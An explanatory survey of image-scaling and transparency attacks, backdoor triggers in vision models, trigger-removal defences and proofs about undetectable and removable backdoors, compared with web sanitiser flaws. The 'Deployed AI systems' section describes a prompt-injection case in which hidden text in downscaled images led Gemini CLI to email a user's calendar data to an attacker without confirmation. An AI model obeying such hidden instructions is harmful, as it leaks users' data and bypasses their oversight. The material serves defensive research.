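The researchers showed manipulated pictures to 36 people and asked what was in them. With the OpenCV and TensorFlow methods, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once β was above 5. They always noticed them with Pillow's two main methods. Pillow increases σ as β increases, so every original pixel affects the result, and an attacker has to change so many pixels that the hidden picture becomes visible.

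The web has had similar flaws, in which the user and the program received different information. Ali and Smith describe one from 2003, when Internet Explorer could display a trusted site's address while fetching a page from a malicious one.

### A trigger that appears only after resizing

In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used the same effect to hide a backdoor's trigger, a black square in the corner of the picture. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 256 × 256 pixels and trained a model that shrank them back to 32 × 32. The square was hard to notice at the larger size but appeared clearly in the small image the model received.

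When 5% of the training images contained the square trigger, the backdoor worked almost every time, whether or not the researchers hid the square. They could instead hide it in the training images. Someone checking the training set could then overlook a trigger such as a sticker on a road sign, and the attacker could later use a real sticker without manipulating any files.

The hidden square left some unusual noise in the corner, which Quiring and Rieck thought a quick check would probably miss. Two existing detectors also missed it. Both shrank the picture, enlarged it again and compared the result with the original, but the square was too small to change the comparison much.

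*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) tested two later approaches that did better than earlier detectors. One looks for the regular spacing of the altered pixels, and the other compares the pixels that the resizing method uses with those around them. When the attack replaced the whole picture, both caught at least 99% of cases. When it added only a small trigger, the first caught 90% and the second at least 75%. However, an attacker who knew about the detectors could evade the first but not the second, so the researchers recommend using both.

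These experiments show that a trigger can be nearly invisible in the image file but clearly visible in the model's input. They don't test a trigger-removal defence, because the only processing step was ordinary resizing. They only suggest that such a defence would miss the trigger if it examined the full-size image.

Developers can avoid a mismatch by running the defence on the resized pixels the model receives. The advisory on DOMPurify's re-contextualisation flaw gives similar advice for web pages.

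### Making every pixel count

Quiring, Klein and colleagues proposed three fixes. The simplest is area scaling, an existing method that divides the picture into blocks and averages all the pixels in each one. The other two keep the resizing method but first replace the pixels it will use. A median filter replaces each of these pixels with the middle value of its neighbours, and a random filter replaces it with a neighbour picked at random.

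The researchers tested all three against attacks designed to defeat them. The table also shows how often the two filters left the model's answer unchanged on ordinary images.

| Fix | Answer unchanged on ordinary images | Attack designed to defeat the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Area scaling | Not reported | Always changed the label, but the second picture was visible |
| Median filter | 98.9% to 99.6% | Had little success until it could change about 40% of nearby pixels, and left clear traces at 20% |
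| Random filter | 89.1% to 98.0% | Needed to change even more pixels |

Area scaling makes the large picture and the small one show the same thing, so anyone who checks the large one also knows what is in the small one. The attacker could still get any label, but this doesn't mean area scaling failed, because an attacker who doesn't mind being obvious can always get the label "wolf" by submitting an ordinary photograph of a wolf. Area scaling doesn't reveal whether the picture is malicious. If it contains a trigger, the trigger is now visible at full size, but a person or a program still has to recognise it.

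The median filter also repaired manipulated pictures, and the model then gave the same answer as for the original picture in at least 99.6% of cases. With area scaling, traces of the attack sometimes led to a wrong answer, though not the one the attacker wanted. Both fixes take longer than the fastest resizing methods, but much less time than the model takes to classify a picture.

Quiring and colleagues call this a "rare success" for defenders in this field and attribute it to the simplicity of resizing. A resizing method is a short, fixed calculation, so they could work out exactly which pixels mattered, which nobody can do for a large neural network. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes such defences as a form of input sanitisation for machine learning.

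The success is limited to resizing. Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* that an attacker can exploit weaknesses in the resizing method and the model together. They designed an attack that does this using only the model's final answers, and they conclude that most existing scaling defences are ineffective against it. Their result is consistent with the finding that area scaling makes hidden pictures visible, but it shows that a model can still make mistakes about a picture that people see correctly.

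### Transparent layers

Some image files contain information that one program uses and another ignores. A PNG file can record each pixel's transparency as well as its colour. A program that displays the picture uses the transparency to blend the colours, but many vision programs discard it. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) describes files that exploit this difference. In one example, a person sees an aeroplane but the vision model receives a picture of a baby carriage.

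In a follow-up, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), the researchers gave GPT-4 Vision a stock chart. A person would have seen the price rising, but the model described a hidden chart in which it fell. One limitation was that the light and dark areas of the two pictures had to roughly match.

Both tests date from early 2024, so they are poor evidence about current models. They still show that a person and a model can get different pictures from the same file even when nobody resizes it. A possible fix is to blend the transparent layer into the picture once, before any person, defence or model uses it.

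### Deployed AI systems

When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the defences against scaling attacks, Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said nobody had yet reported a real attack. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) later showed that these attacks worked on widely used products. It describes pictures that looked harmless at full size but showed written instructions once the system had shrunk them. The AI model then followed the instructions.

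In the most serious demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The assistant had access to the user's calendar through Zapier, a service that connects apps. The connection's default settings approved every action automatically, so the assistant emailed calendar data to the attacker without asking the user. Similar pictures worked on Google Assistant on an Android phone, Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Genspark, among others.

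Users had little chance of noticing, because Gemini CLI showed no preview and Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead of the smaller one the model received.

These were demonstrations by security researchers, and none involved a backdoor. The hidden content was text instructions for a language model, whereas a trigger works only on a model that someone has tampered with. But the demonstrations show that the mismatch Xiao and colleagues found in 2019 still existed in commercial systems in 2025.

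Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads so that the system doesn't have to shrink them. If the system has to alter a picture, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive. The browser's `setHTML` method follows the same principle by inserting the exact tree it has checked. The most important recommendation is that an AI system should require the user's confirmation before it does anything sensitive, whatever the picture contains.

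Trail of Bits also advises against relying on the least vulnerable resizing method, whereas Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling in many cases. The demonstrations don't show whose advice is better, because Trail of Bits built its pictures for three other methods. Area scaling has done well in the tests so far, but a preview would also reveal changes unrelated to resizing, such as a discarded transparent layer.

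### Two models, two judgements

A defence and the model it protects can interpret identical pixels differently. The defence has to determine which parts of the picture belong there, and it may keep something that the model responds to as a trigger. This is a looser parallel with a parser differential, because no standard defines the right interpretation of a picture.

The risk depends on where the defence gets its judgement:

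| Defence | How it decides what to remove | What rebuilds the image |
|---|---|---|
| Februus | A heatmap from the protected model | A separately trained image generator |
| BDMAE | A separate autoencoder and the protected model's labels | The same autoencoder |
| TRIM | A separate segmentation model and the protected model's labels | Nearby pixels or Stable Diffusion |
| SemPurify | It blurs the whole image | Stable Diffusion, guided by a separate tagging model |
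| ODPure | It damages the whole image in 45 ways | A separate diffusion-based restorer |

Februus uses the protected model to find which region of the image influenced its answer. This should reduce disagreement between the defence and the model, since a trigger has to influence the model in order to work. But the attacker may have trained that model, and could have trained it to give a misleading heatmap. The other defences rely at least partly on a model that the attacker presumably hasn't tampered with, but that model contains no information about what the backdoor responds to.

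### When the heatmap misses

A heatmap can miss a trigger even if nobody has tried to manipulate it. Sun and colleagues' single-pixel trigger sometimes got past Februus when they set the defence's threshold high enough to protect clean accuracy.

Doan and colleagues had a similar result with a partial backdoor, which worked only for 50 of the 170 people in a face-recognition model. Februus cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.95% to 15.24%, whereas it cut the ASR of ordinary backdoors to almost zero. They could have reduced the partial backdoor's ASR further, but only by accepting lower accuracy. The higher ASR suggests that Februus sometimes left part of the trigger in place, possibly because the model had to consider the face as well as the trigger, which could have spread the heat over both.

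Doan and colleagues then tried to mislead the heatmap. In the first test, they trained models on Belgian traffic signs with an extra penalty for any heat on images with a trigger. A weak penalty made little or no difference to Februus. A strong one made the backdoor less reliable and lowered the model's ordinary accuracy. It also cut the model's average confidence to below 20%, which a customer could easily notice. They tried other training methods, such as making the heatmap random, and saw similar trends.

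The second test added noise to the whole image. Enough noise did move the heatmap away from the trigger, but the trigger then no longer changed the model's output, so the attack failed.

They didn't find a way to mislead the heatmap by changing only the trigger, and described finding one as an open challenge. In earlier work on SentiNet, changes confined to a patch only drew the heatmap towards that patch. Neither moving the trigger nor splitting it into pieces helped the attacker, and splitting it left an attack success rate of 0.32%.

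These results support Februus's idea that a trigger strong enough to control the model is hard to hide from the model's own heatmap. But Doan and colleagues were testing their own defence, and the limitations they list include possible evasion through training. The evidence shows that a heatmap can miss a trigger that still works, but it only partly supports the stronger claim that an attacker can cause this on purpose and keep a reliable backdoor.

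### When a separate model keeps the trigger

ODPure restores images with a diffusion model trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. This model uses no information about the protected detector, so whoever planted the detector's backdoor has no influence over the restorer. But the restorer still has to separate the noise in a damaged picture from marks that belong to the scene.

Zeng and colleagues think this decision explains why a plain white patch survived so often in their adaptive tests. The patch has no fine texture for the damage to destroy, so the restorer may preserve what remains as part of the scene's structure. They offer a similar explanation for the Poké Ball sticker, a trigger that looked like a real object. The restorer probably treated it as a coherent object.

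If they are right, the restorer kept the patch because it looked like harmless content, and the detector then responded to it as a trigger. A sanitiser and a browser can interpret the same input differently in much the same way. Evtimov and colleagues had predicted in 2020 that a sanitiser based on a trained model would have blind spots of its own.

The evidence partly supports this parallel. The triggers survived, but the explanation comes from reasoning about the restorer, and Zeng and colleagues hedge it with "may" and "likely". They report no test to determine whether the restorer actively preserved the patch or the damage was too weak to disable it.

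The Poké Ball is also weaker evidence than it seems. The white patch survived more often in all twelve combinations of attack, detector and dataset, so imitating a real object helped the attacker less than having no texture.

### Can cleaning create a trigger?

Klein and Johns found that web sanitisers have sometimes turned harmless input into a working attack. The equivalent for images would be a picture x that the protected model M classifies correctly before cleaning, but whose cleaned version S(x) activates the backdoor, so that M(S(x)) is the attacker's label.

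Quiring and Rieck demonstrated something close to this with their black square, which was barely visible in the file and appeared when software shrank the picture. This fits the definition of a mutation attack, because the picture looks harmless when someone checks it and becomes harmful when a program rewrites it. But the program was an ordinary resizing tool, not a defence designed to remove the trigger.

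ODPure's restorer is a more relevant case because it fills in missing detail and could in principle rebuild a trigger that the damage had disabled. For one kind of damage, blurring, Zeng and colleagues found that restoration weakened the trigger a little more on average. In an attack that hides objects, their chessboard trigger still worked 34.5% of the time after blurring alone and 30.0% after blurring and restoration. The restorer could still have revived the trigger in individual pictures.

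For the white patch and the Poké Ball, the tables give the ASR only before and after the whole process, so a trigger that stayed active throughout would produce the same figures as one that the damage disabled and the restorer rebuilt. Zeng and colleagues describe the first possibility, in which cleaning leaves remnants of the trigger. The second would be mutation, in which the cleaning itself does the harm.

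Mutation would also be hard to detect with the usual measures. ASR is measured only on pictures with a trigger, and nearly all of those already fool the model before cleaning. Clean accuracy would fall if cleaning activated a backdoor in a harmless picture, but it would fall by the same amount if cleaning blurred a stop sign so that the model classified it as a warning sign. Researchers could tell these cases apart by counting how many correctly classified pictures move to the attacker's class after cleaning, and comparing that count with the count for a model that has no backdoor.

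Neither Doan and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues report a case in which their defence created or reactivated a trigger. The parallel between mutation attacks and trigger-removal defences is only a suggestion.

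## What can be proved about removing triggers?

Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover every input an attacker might supply. But it depends on assumptions, and both web sanitisers and trigger-removal defences are often used in conditions where those assumptions fail.

### Checking a sanitiser on all inputs at once

A simple sanitiser reads text one character at a time, stores very little, and writes output for each character. Computer scientists call such a program a finite-state transducer. It has a fixed number of internal states, so an algorithm can work out what it does to every possible string without running it on any.

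Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues (2011), in *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK*, designed a language, BEK, for writing sanitisers as transducers. Each step has a condition such as "any character that isn't a letter", which avoids listing every character in Unicode. BEK can check four things about a sanitiser S:

- Idempotence: a second pass changes nothing, so S(S(x)) = S(x) for every x.
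- Commutativity: S and another sanitiser give the same result in either order.
- Equivalence: S and another sanitiser always give the same output.
- Possible outputs: whether S can ever produce a particular string, such as a known attack. If it can, BEK finds an input that makes it do so.

Escaping is often not idempotent. A routine that escapes ampersands turns `salt & pepper` into `salt &amp; pepper`, and a second pass turns that into `salt &amp;amp; pepper`, so readers see a stray code. The filter that turns `spspamam` into "spam" is also not idempotent, because a second pass would delete the word. Only the filter's fault is a security hole, since double escaping just garbles the text, so a lack of idempotence is a warning rather than proof that a routine is unsafe. Idempotence doesn't prove safety either, since a program that returns its input unchanged is idempotent.

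About 79% of the sanitisers that Hooimeijer and colleagues examined were idempotent, but only 28.6% commuted. They also hired freelance programmers to write the same HTML escaping function, compared seven versions, and found that most disagreed on some inputs. Two of Microsoft's own versions also differed, because one escaped single quotes and the other didn't. BEK detected this difference in under a second.

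### Adding the rest of the page

A site joins the cleaned text to its own markup, and the browser may then rewrite the result when a script inserts it with innerHTML. Lin and Barceló (2015), in *String Solving with Word Equations and Transducers*, wanted a logic that could describe all of these steps. For a comment on the recipe site, the question might be whether any comment satisfies these four lines:

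- a = R<sub>1</sub>(comment), where R<sub>1</sub> is the site's escaping routine
- b = w<sub>1</sub>aw<sub>2</sub>, where w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> are the site's own markup
- page = R<sub>2</sub>(b), where R<sub>2</sub> is the browser's rewriting
- page matches P, a pattern that describes an attack

If no comment does, the site is safe from P. But no algorithm can answer every question of this general kind, even if the transducers only delete certain characters. Lin and Barceló proved that an algorithm does exist when the program defines each string once, using only strings it has already defined, as in the four lines above. Its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. A narrower version of the problem that covers all their examples needs only exponential time.

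One of their examples involves two escaping functions from Google's Closure library, which protect a page only if the programmer applies the JavaScript one before the HTML one. Hooimeijer and colleagues describe a similar pair from another Google library and say the opposite order is safe. The two pairs may differ enough to reverse the safe order, or one paper may have it wrong. Both possibilities are good reasons for a programmer to have software check the order.

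Each of these proofs rules out only one pattern, P, and researchers take their patterns from past vulnerabilities. A match can also be a false alarm, because a pattern usually covers some harmless strings. The software has to unroll any loop in the program a fixed number of times.

The biggest gap is in modelling the browser. Lin and Barceló's R<sub>2</sub> is a transducer that decodes character codes, but a transducer can't keep track of tags nested to arbitrary depth, so it can't represent the browser's general rules for repairing a page's tree. Bentkowski used those rules to get past DOMPurify. The method suits escaping routines much better than sanitisers that parse HTML.

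### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) proves that, for some images, no patch up to a given size can change the defended model's answer. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence, fills the patch with any pixels, and puts it anywhere in the image. The defender needs only an upper estimate of the patch's size. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts the method to images with several labels, still describes *PatchCleanser* as the state of the art for single-label images.

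PatchCleanser works as follows:

1. It covers part of the image with a mask and asks the model for a label. It repeats this with every mask in a fixed set, and if all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they don't agree, it notes the most common label and lists the masks that gave a different one.
3. It takes each listed mask in turn, leaves it in place and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If the label stays the same throughout, it returns that label.
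4. If no listed mask passes this test, it returns the most common label.

Suppose a stop sign has a patch on it, and the set contains four masks, A to D, of which only C covers the patch. The model outputs "speed limit" with A or B, "stop" with C and "warning" with D. The most common label is "speed limit", so PatchCleanser tests C and D, the masks that gave other labels. Adding C to D covers the patch and changes the label from "warning" to "stop", so D fails. When PatchCleanser adds each mask to C, the patch stays covered and the label is always "stop", so it returns "stop".

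The first of the guarantee's two conditions is that at least one mask covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and a patch of 32 × 32 (about 2% of the image), a defender who has enough compute for six mask positions in each direction would space them 33 pixels apart and use 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide.

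The second condition is that the model labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations to check.

If both conditions hold, some mask hides the patch completely. The model then receives exactly the masked image it would have received without the patch, and labels it correctly. PatchCleanser can return an answer at three points, and it can't be wrong at any of them:

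- After one mask, it returns a label only if all the masks agree. They can't all agree on a wrong label, because the mask that hides the patch gives the right one.
- After two masks, it returns a label only if all the second masks agree. One of them hides the patch, so again they can't all agree on a wrong label.
- If it falls back on the most common label and that label is wrong, the mask that hides the patch must have been on the list. But that mask would have passed the test, because the clean image gets the right label under every pair, so PatchCleanser would already have returned the right label.

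Unlike Februus or TRIM, PatchCleanser doesn't have to locate the patch, so an attacker can't defeat it by distorting a heatmap or splitting an outline. The drawback is that the model has to recognise pictures with large pieces missing. Using fewer masks would save time, but each would have to be bigger. PatchCleanser also fine-tunes the model on images with pieces cut out, according to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). A customer of an online service usually can't fine-tune the model.

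On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser's clean accuracy was 83.9%, and 62.1% of the test images met the conditions for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Those images are safe from every such patch, including ones not yet invented. But checking the second condition requires the true label, so the 62.1% is an estimate of how the defence will do in use and doesn't guarantee that any particular new photograph is safe.

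### Using certificates on backdoored models

PatchCleanser was designed for attacks on a finished model, not for models that an attacker has trained. Researchers who applied patch certificates to backdoors had little success.

*BadEncoder* (2021) describes a backdoor in a pre-trained image encoder, a network that other developers use as the first part of their own classifiers. The researchers protected the resulting classifiers with PatchGuard, an older certified defence that limits how much of the image each internal feature can depend on. The attack success rate fell, but the certified accuracy was 0%. Both results are possible because the certificate has to hold for every possible patch, even if each image has a different one, whereas a backdoor attacker uses the same trigger every time. A certified accuracy of 0% means that PatchGuard could not guarantee any correct predictions, but some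 attacks could still fail.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a test of PatchCleanser itself on "natural backdoors", patterns that make a normally trained model output a chosen label even though nobody planted them. Certified robustness was close to 0% for all four kinds tested. The researchers attribute this to triggers that are large or spread out, since a mask big enough to cover one also hides too much of a clean image. Neither study tested PatchCleanser on a small patch trigger planted by an attacker, where one might expect it to do best.

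Randomised smoothing offers another kind of certificate. Usually, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the model label each one and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, no change to the image below a certain size can overturn it.

That guarantee assumes the model is right about most of the images near the original. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a malicious trainer can break this assumption. If the trainer makes the model wrong about a chosen image and everything close to it, the model will be wrong about the noisy copies too. The affected images are such a small share of all possible images that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

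Two papers from 2020 extend smoothing to cover training as well:

- *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds noise to both the training data and the test image. Its experiments on part of MNIST showed that certification was possible in principle, but existing smoothing methods had "limited effectiveness".
- *RAB* (2020) adds noise to make many versions of a training set that may be poisoned, and trains a separate classifier on each.

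Both methods are for someone who controls training but doesn't trust the data. They can't help a customer who receives a finished model and wants to clean each image at run time.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Such a customer might prefer to inspect the model and reject it if it has a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that backdoors are sometimes impossible to detect.

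One of their constructions uses digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A user who can only query the model would in effect have to forge a signature to find an input that exposes the backdoor. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can forge one, and much of internet security depends on this being true. The guarantee doesn't cover a user who can read the model's weights.

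Their other result covers such a user, even one who also has the training data, but only for certain models built on random features. The attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that these models have just one hidden layer, whereas a modern image classifier has dozens.

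In these proofs, "undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honest one much better than by guessing. This doesn't rule out making the backdoor useless without detecting it.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) compare removal to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method is based on self-correction, an idea from the 1980s that they introduce with the example of a faulty adding program.

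Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping round after 99, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 20 + 30 suspects that this sum may be one of them. Instead of asking for it directly, the user picks a random number, say 57, and asks for three other calculations:

- 20 + 57 = 77
- 30 − 57 = 73, after wrapping round
- 77 + 73 = 50, after wrapping round

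The 57 cancels out and leaves the right answer. If the errors are independent, all three calculations are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the process with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, which soon becomes very reliable. The user never finds out whether P gets 20 + 30 wrong.

A backdoor attacker can choose the input x* on which the model is wrong, but can't make it wrong on most inputs without ruining its accuracy. The defender therefore runs the model on random inputs and works out the answer for x* from its outputs.

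This requires a known relationship between the right answers for different inputs. For example, if the right answer is a linear function of the input, the defender can choose two random points on a straight line with x*. Suppose the points are 5 and 10 units from x* in the same direction, and the model gives 10 and 12. The answer rises by 2 over 5 units, so it must be 8 at x*. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so that a few corrupted answers don't matter. The defender has to sample the two points carefully, because the model's average accuracy applies to each point only if that point looks like an ordinary random input.

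Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removal works when the true labels are close to one of three kinds of function:

| True labels are close to | What the defender gets | What the method relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | A safe answer for one input at a time | Random inputs on a line with x* |
| A polynomial | A safe answer for one input at a time | A similar calculation, with errors that grow quickly with the polynomial's degree |
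| A "Fourier-heavy" function | A whole clean model | The suspect model and some trusted labelled examples |

A Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree, takes yes-or-no inputs and depends strongly on a few simple patterns in them. The defender uses the suspect model to find the important patterns, then measures their weights again with trusted examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same important patterns, so the attacker cannot influence the result.

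In all three cases the defender needs to query the model but not see its weights. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The defender must also know how ordinary inputs are distributed.

The guarantee limits the attacker's influence. For any x*, the defender gets essentially the answer that a clean model would have given, though that answer may still be wrong. An undetectable backdoor can therefore still be removable, since removal doesn't require the defender to tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The defender only has to produce an answer that would be nearly the same with either model, and the proof relies on what is known about the true labels, not on anything found inside the model.

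Image defences such as ZIP and SampDetox still give the model a version of the same picture. This is closer to randomised smoothing than to self-correction, and the 2024 proofs don't cover it.

### Detecting a hostile input or correcting the answer

The work on undetectable backdoors is about whether a backdoor in a model can be detected, whereas Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study defences against hostile inputs. They distinguish detection, which flags an input that would fool the model, from mitigation, which must either give a correct answer or flag the input.

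For classification, anyone who can build a detector can provably build a mitigator, and vice versa. A detector becomes a mitigator if it passes on the model's answer along with any warning. A mitigator becomes a detector if the defender compares its answer with the original model's. If the model labels a sign "speed limit" and the mitigator labels it "stop", at most one can be right, so the defender flags the image.

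Comparing two systems' outputs doesn't work as a detection method when a task has many right answers. Two systems that write text will usually give different replies to the same question, so a detector that flagged every difference would flag nearly everything. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection isn't.

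Gluch and Goldwasser's result that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classifiers assumes that the person who trained the model is honest. They say in a footnote that the two are "not clearly equivalent" when the trainer may be an adversary, so the result doesn't show that an image classifier with an undetectable backdoor can't be cleaned. For this reason, they regard their result as compatible with the 2024 one.

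*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) does allow for a dishonest trainer, and its conclusions are less hopeful. If both sides have unlimited computing power, defending against a backdoor is exactly as hard as learning the task from scratch. With realistic limits, defending is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible for models complex enough for the workings of their calculations to be hidden.

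This doesn't contradict the proofs of removal, which make different assumptions. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the task but not the input, which is random, and they give the defender no correctly labelled examples. In the removal proofs, the attacker chooses the input and has no control over the task.

### How far the proofs are from deployed vision models

The removal proofs need a rule that connects the right answers for different inputs, and there is no obvious one for photographs. You can't work out the label of one street scene from the labels of two other random scenes. Even if a linear rule did describe image labels, the basic method would greatly magnify errors. With n numbers in the input, it keeps the final error below δ only if the model's own error is below δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the model's error would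 have to be about 1/61,000 of the error allowed in the final answer. A second version of the method magnifies errors less, but it assumes that any noise in the true labels is harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models in future.

The proofs that backdoors can be undetectable also apply to networks that differ from real vision models. Bogdanov and colleagues extend the proofs to deep networks, and their backdoors are nearly undetectable even to someone with unlimited computing power. But the first layer has to be a fixed random one that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Unlike a trigger, their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad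 and colleagues (2026) studied two widely used types of image classifier, ResNet and Vision Transformer, but they only conjecture that backdoors in these can be undetectable.

Many attackers can only tamper with training data, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what they can hide. If the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters the model only through the labels of training examples, the training process has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

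Kaneko's experiments used language models, but the argument doesn't depend on the type of network. The argument doesn't apply if the attacker edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded an image classifier is unlikely to have. Kaneko also stresses that reconstructing the rule is a separate problem from removing the backdoor.

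## Where does the comparison with web sanitisers break down?

A sanitiser and a trigger-removal defence both alter an input before an interpreter M acts on it, but a browser and a backdoored classifier are very different interpreters. Some differences help the vision model's defender, and others help the attacker.

### A standard to test against

The HTML standard describes how a browser should turn any text into a tree. If a sanitiser and a browser build different trees from the same text, a researcher can usually look up which one is wrong.

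The HTML standard can itself contain the weakness. Suppose a page contains `<div data-content="<u>hello</u>">`. For years, a browser that wrote this element out as text left the angle brackets in the attribute unescaped. That is harmless if the next parser also treats them as part of the attribute, but some mutation attacks make it treat them as a tag. Escaping the brackets protects against this, but Dumez (2016), in *Fix serialization of HTML Element attributes*, proposed that Safari's engine stop escaping them because the standard left them unescaped and Firefox and Chrome followed it.

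But once browser makers agreed the rule was a mistake, a single change corrected it almost everywhere. Since 20 May 2025, the HTML standard has required browsers to write angle brackets in attributes as `&lt;` and `&gt;` (Bentkowski, 2025, *HTML spec change*). Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025) reports that a trial on up to 10% of Chrome's ordinary users found no compatibility problems. In *Escape "&lt;" and "&gt;" in attributes when serializing HTML*, zcorpan asked for the same change in Firefox because it helps against mutation attacks, and Apple included it in a test version of Safari.

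No comparable rule defines the right label for an image. Researchers train classifiers because nobody can write down a rule for recognising a cat, for example. They can only count how often a model agrees with labels that people have chosen.

This makes it hard even to define a trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet. A model trained on these pictures tended to answer "cat" when shown something else with a hat on it. The hats worked as a backdoor, yet each altered training picture showed a fairly believable cat in a hat and was correctly labelled. The team also found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make a model answer "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with its training data.

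Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the images or the attack. They studied how to find poisoned training images, but cleaning images at run time presents the same difficulty, because nothing in a photograph of a dog in a hat shows whether the hat is a trigger. A web sanitiser can follow a rule such as "keep bold tags and remove scripts", but the designer of an image defence has to guess what triggers are like, for instance that they are small or look unnatural, and an attacker can look for one that doesn't fit the guess.

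One group of researchers assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on images with a certain feature when k training images contain it. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the benefit of one more example. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, whereas one more photograph with some sky in it hardly matters. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, an attacker could use the natural feature instead, so a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one. The argument is sensible, and the researchers illustrated it by training 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. But measuring strength requires the training data, so someone who has received only a finished model can't do it.

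The written standard is therefore a considerable advantage for web defenders, even though it has sometimes been wrong.

### Room for damage

Changing one character can break a web page or make it dangerous. The visitor who gave her name as `Ann" title="Chef` needed only a quotation mark to start a new attribute. If a site replaced a tenth of the letters in a comment at random, it would probably garble the advice about stock.

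Images can usually be changed much more than web input without losing their meaning. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, using a small square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Flipping every image left to right cut it to 0.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 93.6%. A dog is still recognisable when flipped, but the flip moves the square away from the place where the model had learned to respond to it.

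How much damage to an image is acceptable depends on the task. Flipping a "keep left" sign turns it into a "keep right" sign. Flipping also failed against a symmetrical trigger, which kept an attack success rate of 98.8%. Even careful restoration can make a model less accurate. In Yu and colleagues' tests on German traffic signs, SemPurify lowered average clean accuracy from 98.08% to 90.81%.

An image defence can also change its input at random, which a web sanitiser couldn't do to a comment. ShrinkPad and the diffusion-based defences do this, so an attacker can't predict exactly which pixels the model will receive.

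Image defenders have an advantage over web defenders because they can use lossy and random cleaning, but a model that can recognise a blurred dog can also learn to recognise a blurred trigger.

### An honest browser and a tampered model

Browser makers don't want their browsers to run attackers' scripts, and when researchers show that a browser rewrites harmless markup into an attack, its makers can fix it. But whoever planted a backdoor in a vision model wanted the model to respond to the trigger, and could have designed it to be hard to repair.

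*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives an extreme example of a backdoor that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, cannot remove. Gradient descent adjusts each of a model's weights according to how much a small change in that weight would alter the model's error. The paper proves that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that it gives exactly the same answers but small changes to any single weight have no effect. Every adjustment is then zero, so the model and any backdoor in it stay the same.

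A customer who tried to retrain such a model would soon notice that nothing was changing, so this is better evidence of what a malicious trainer can do than of what one could hide in practice. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implemented another of the 2022 constructions but didn't test whether that backdoor survives further training.

Control over the interpreter is probably the backdoor attacker's biggest advantage. But it normally ends when the attacker hands over the model.

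### Choosing the defence last

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy assume that the attacker poisons the model before deployment. The model's owner can then choose a defence that the attacker has never seen. A website that uses DOMPurify lacks this advantage, because DOMPurify's code is public and an attacker can privately test new input against it as often as necessary.

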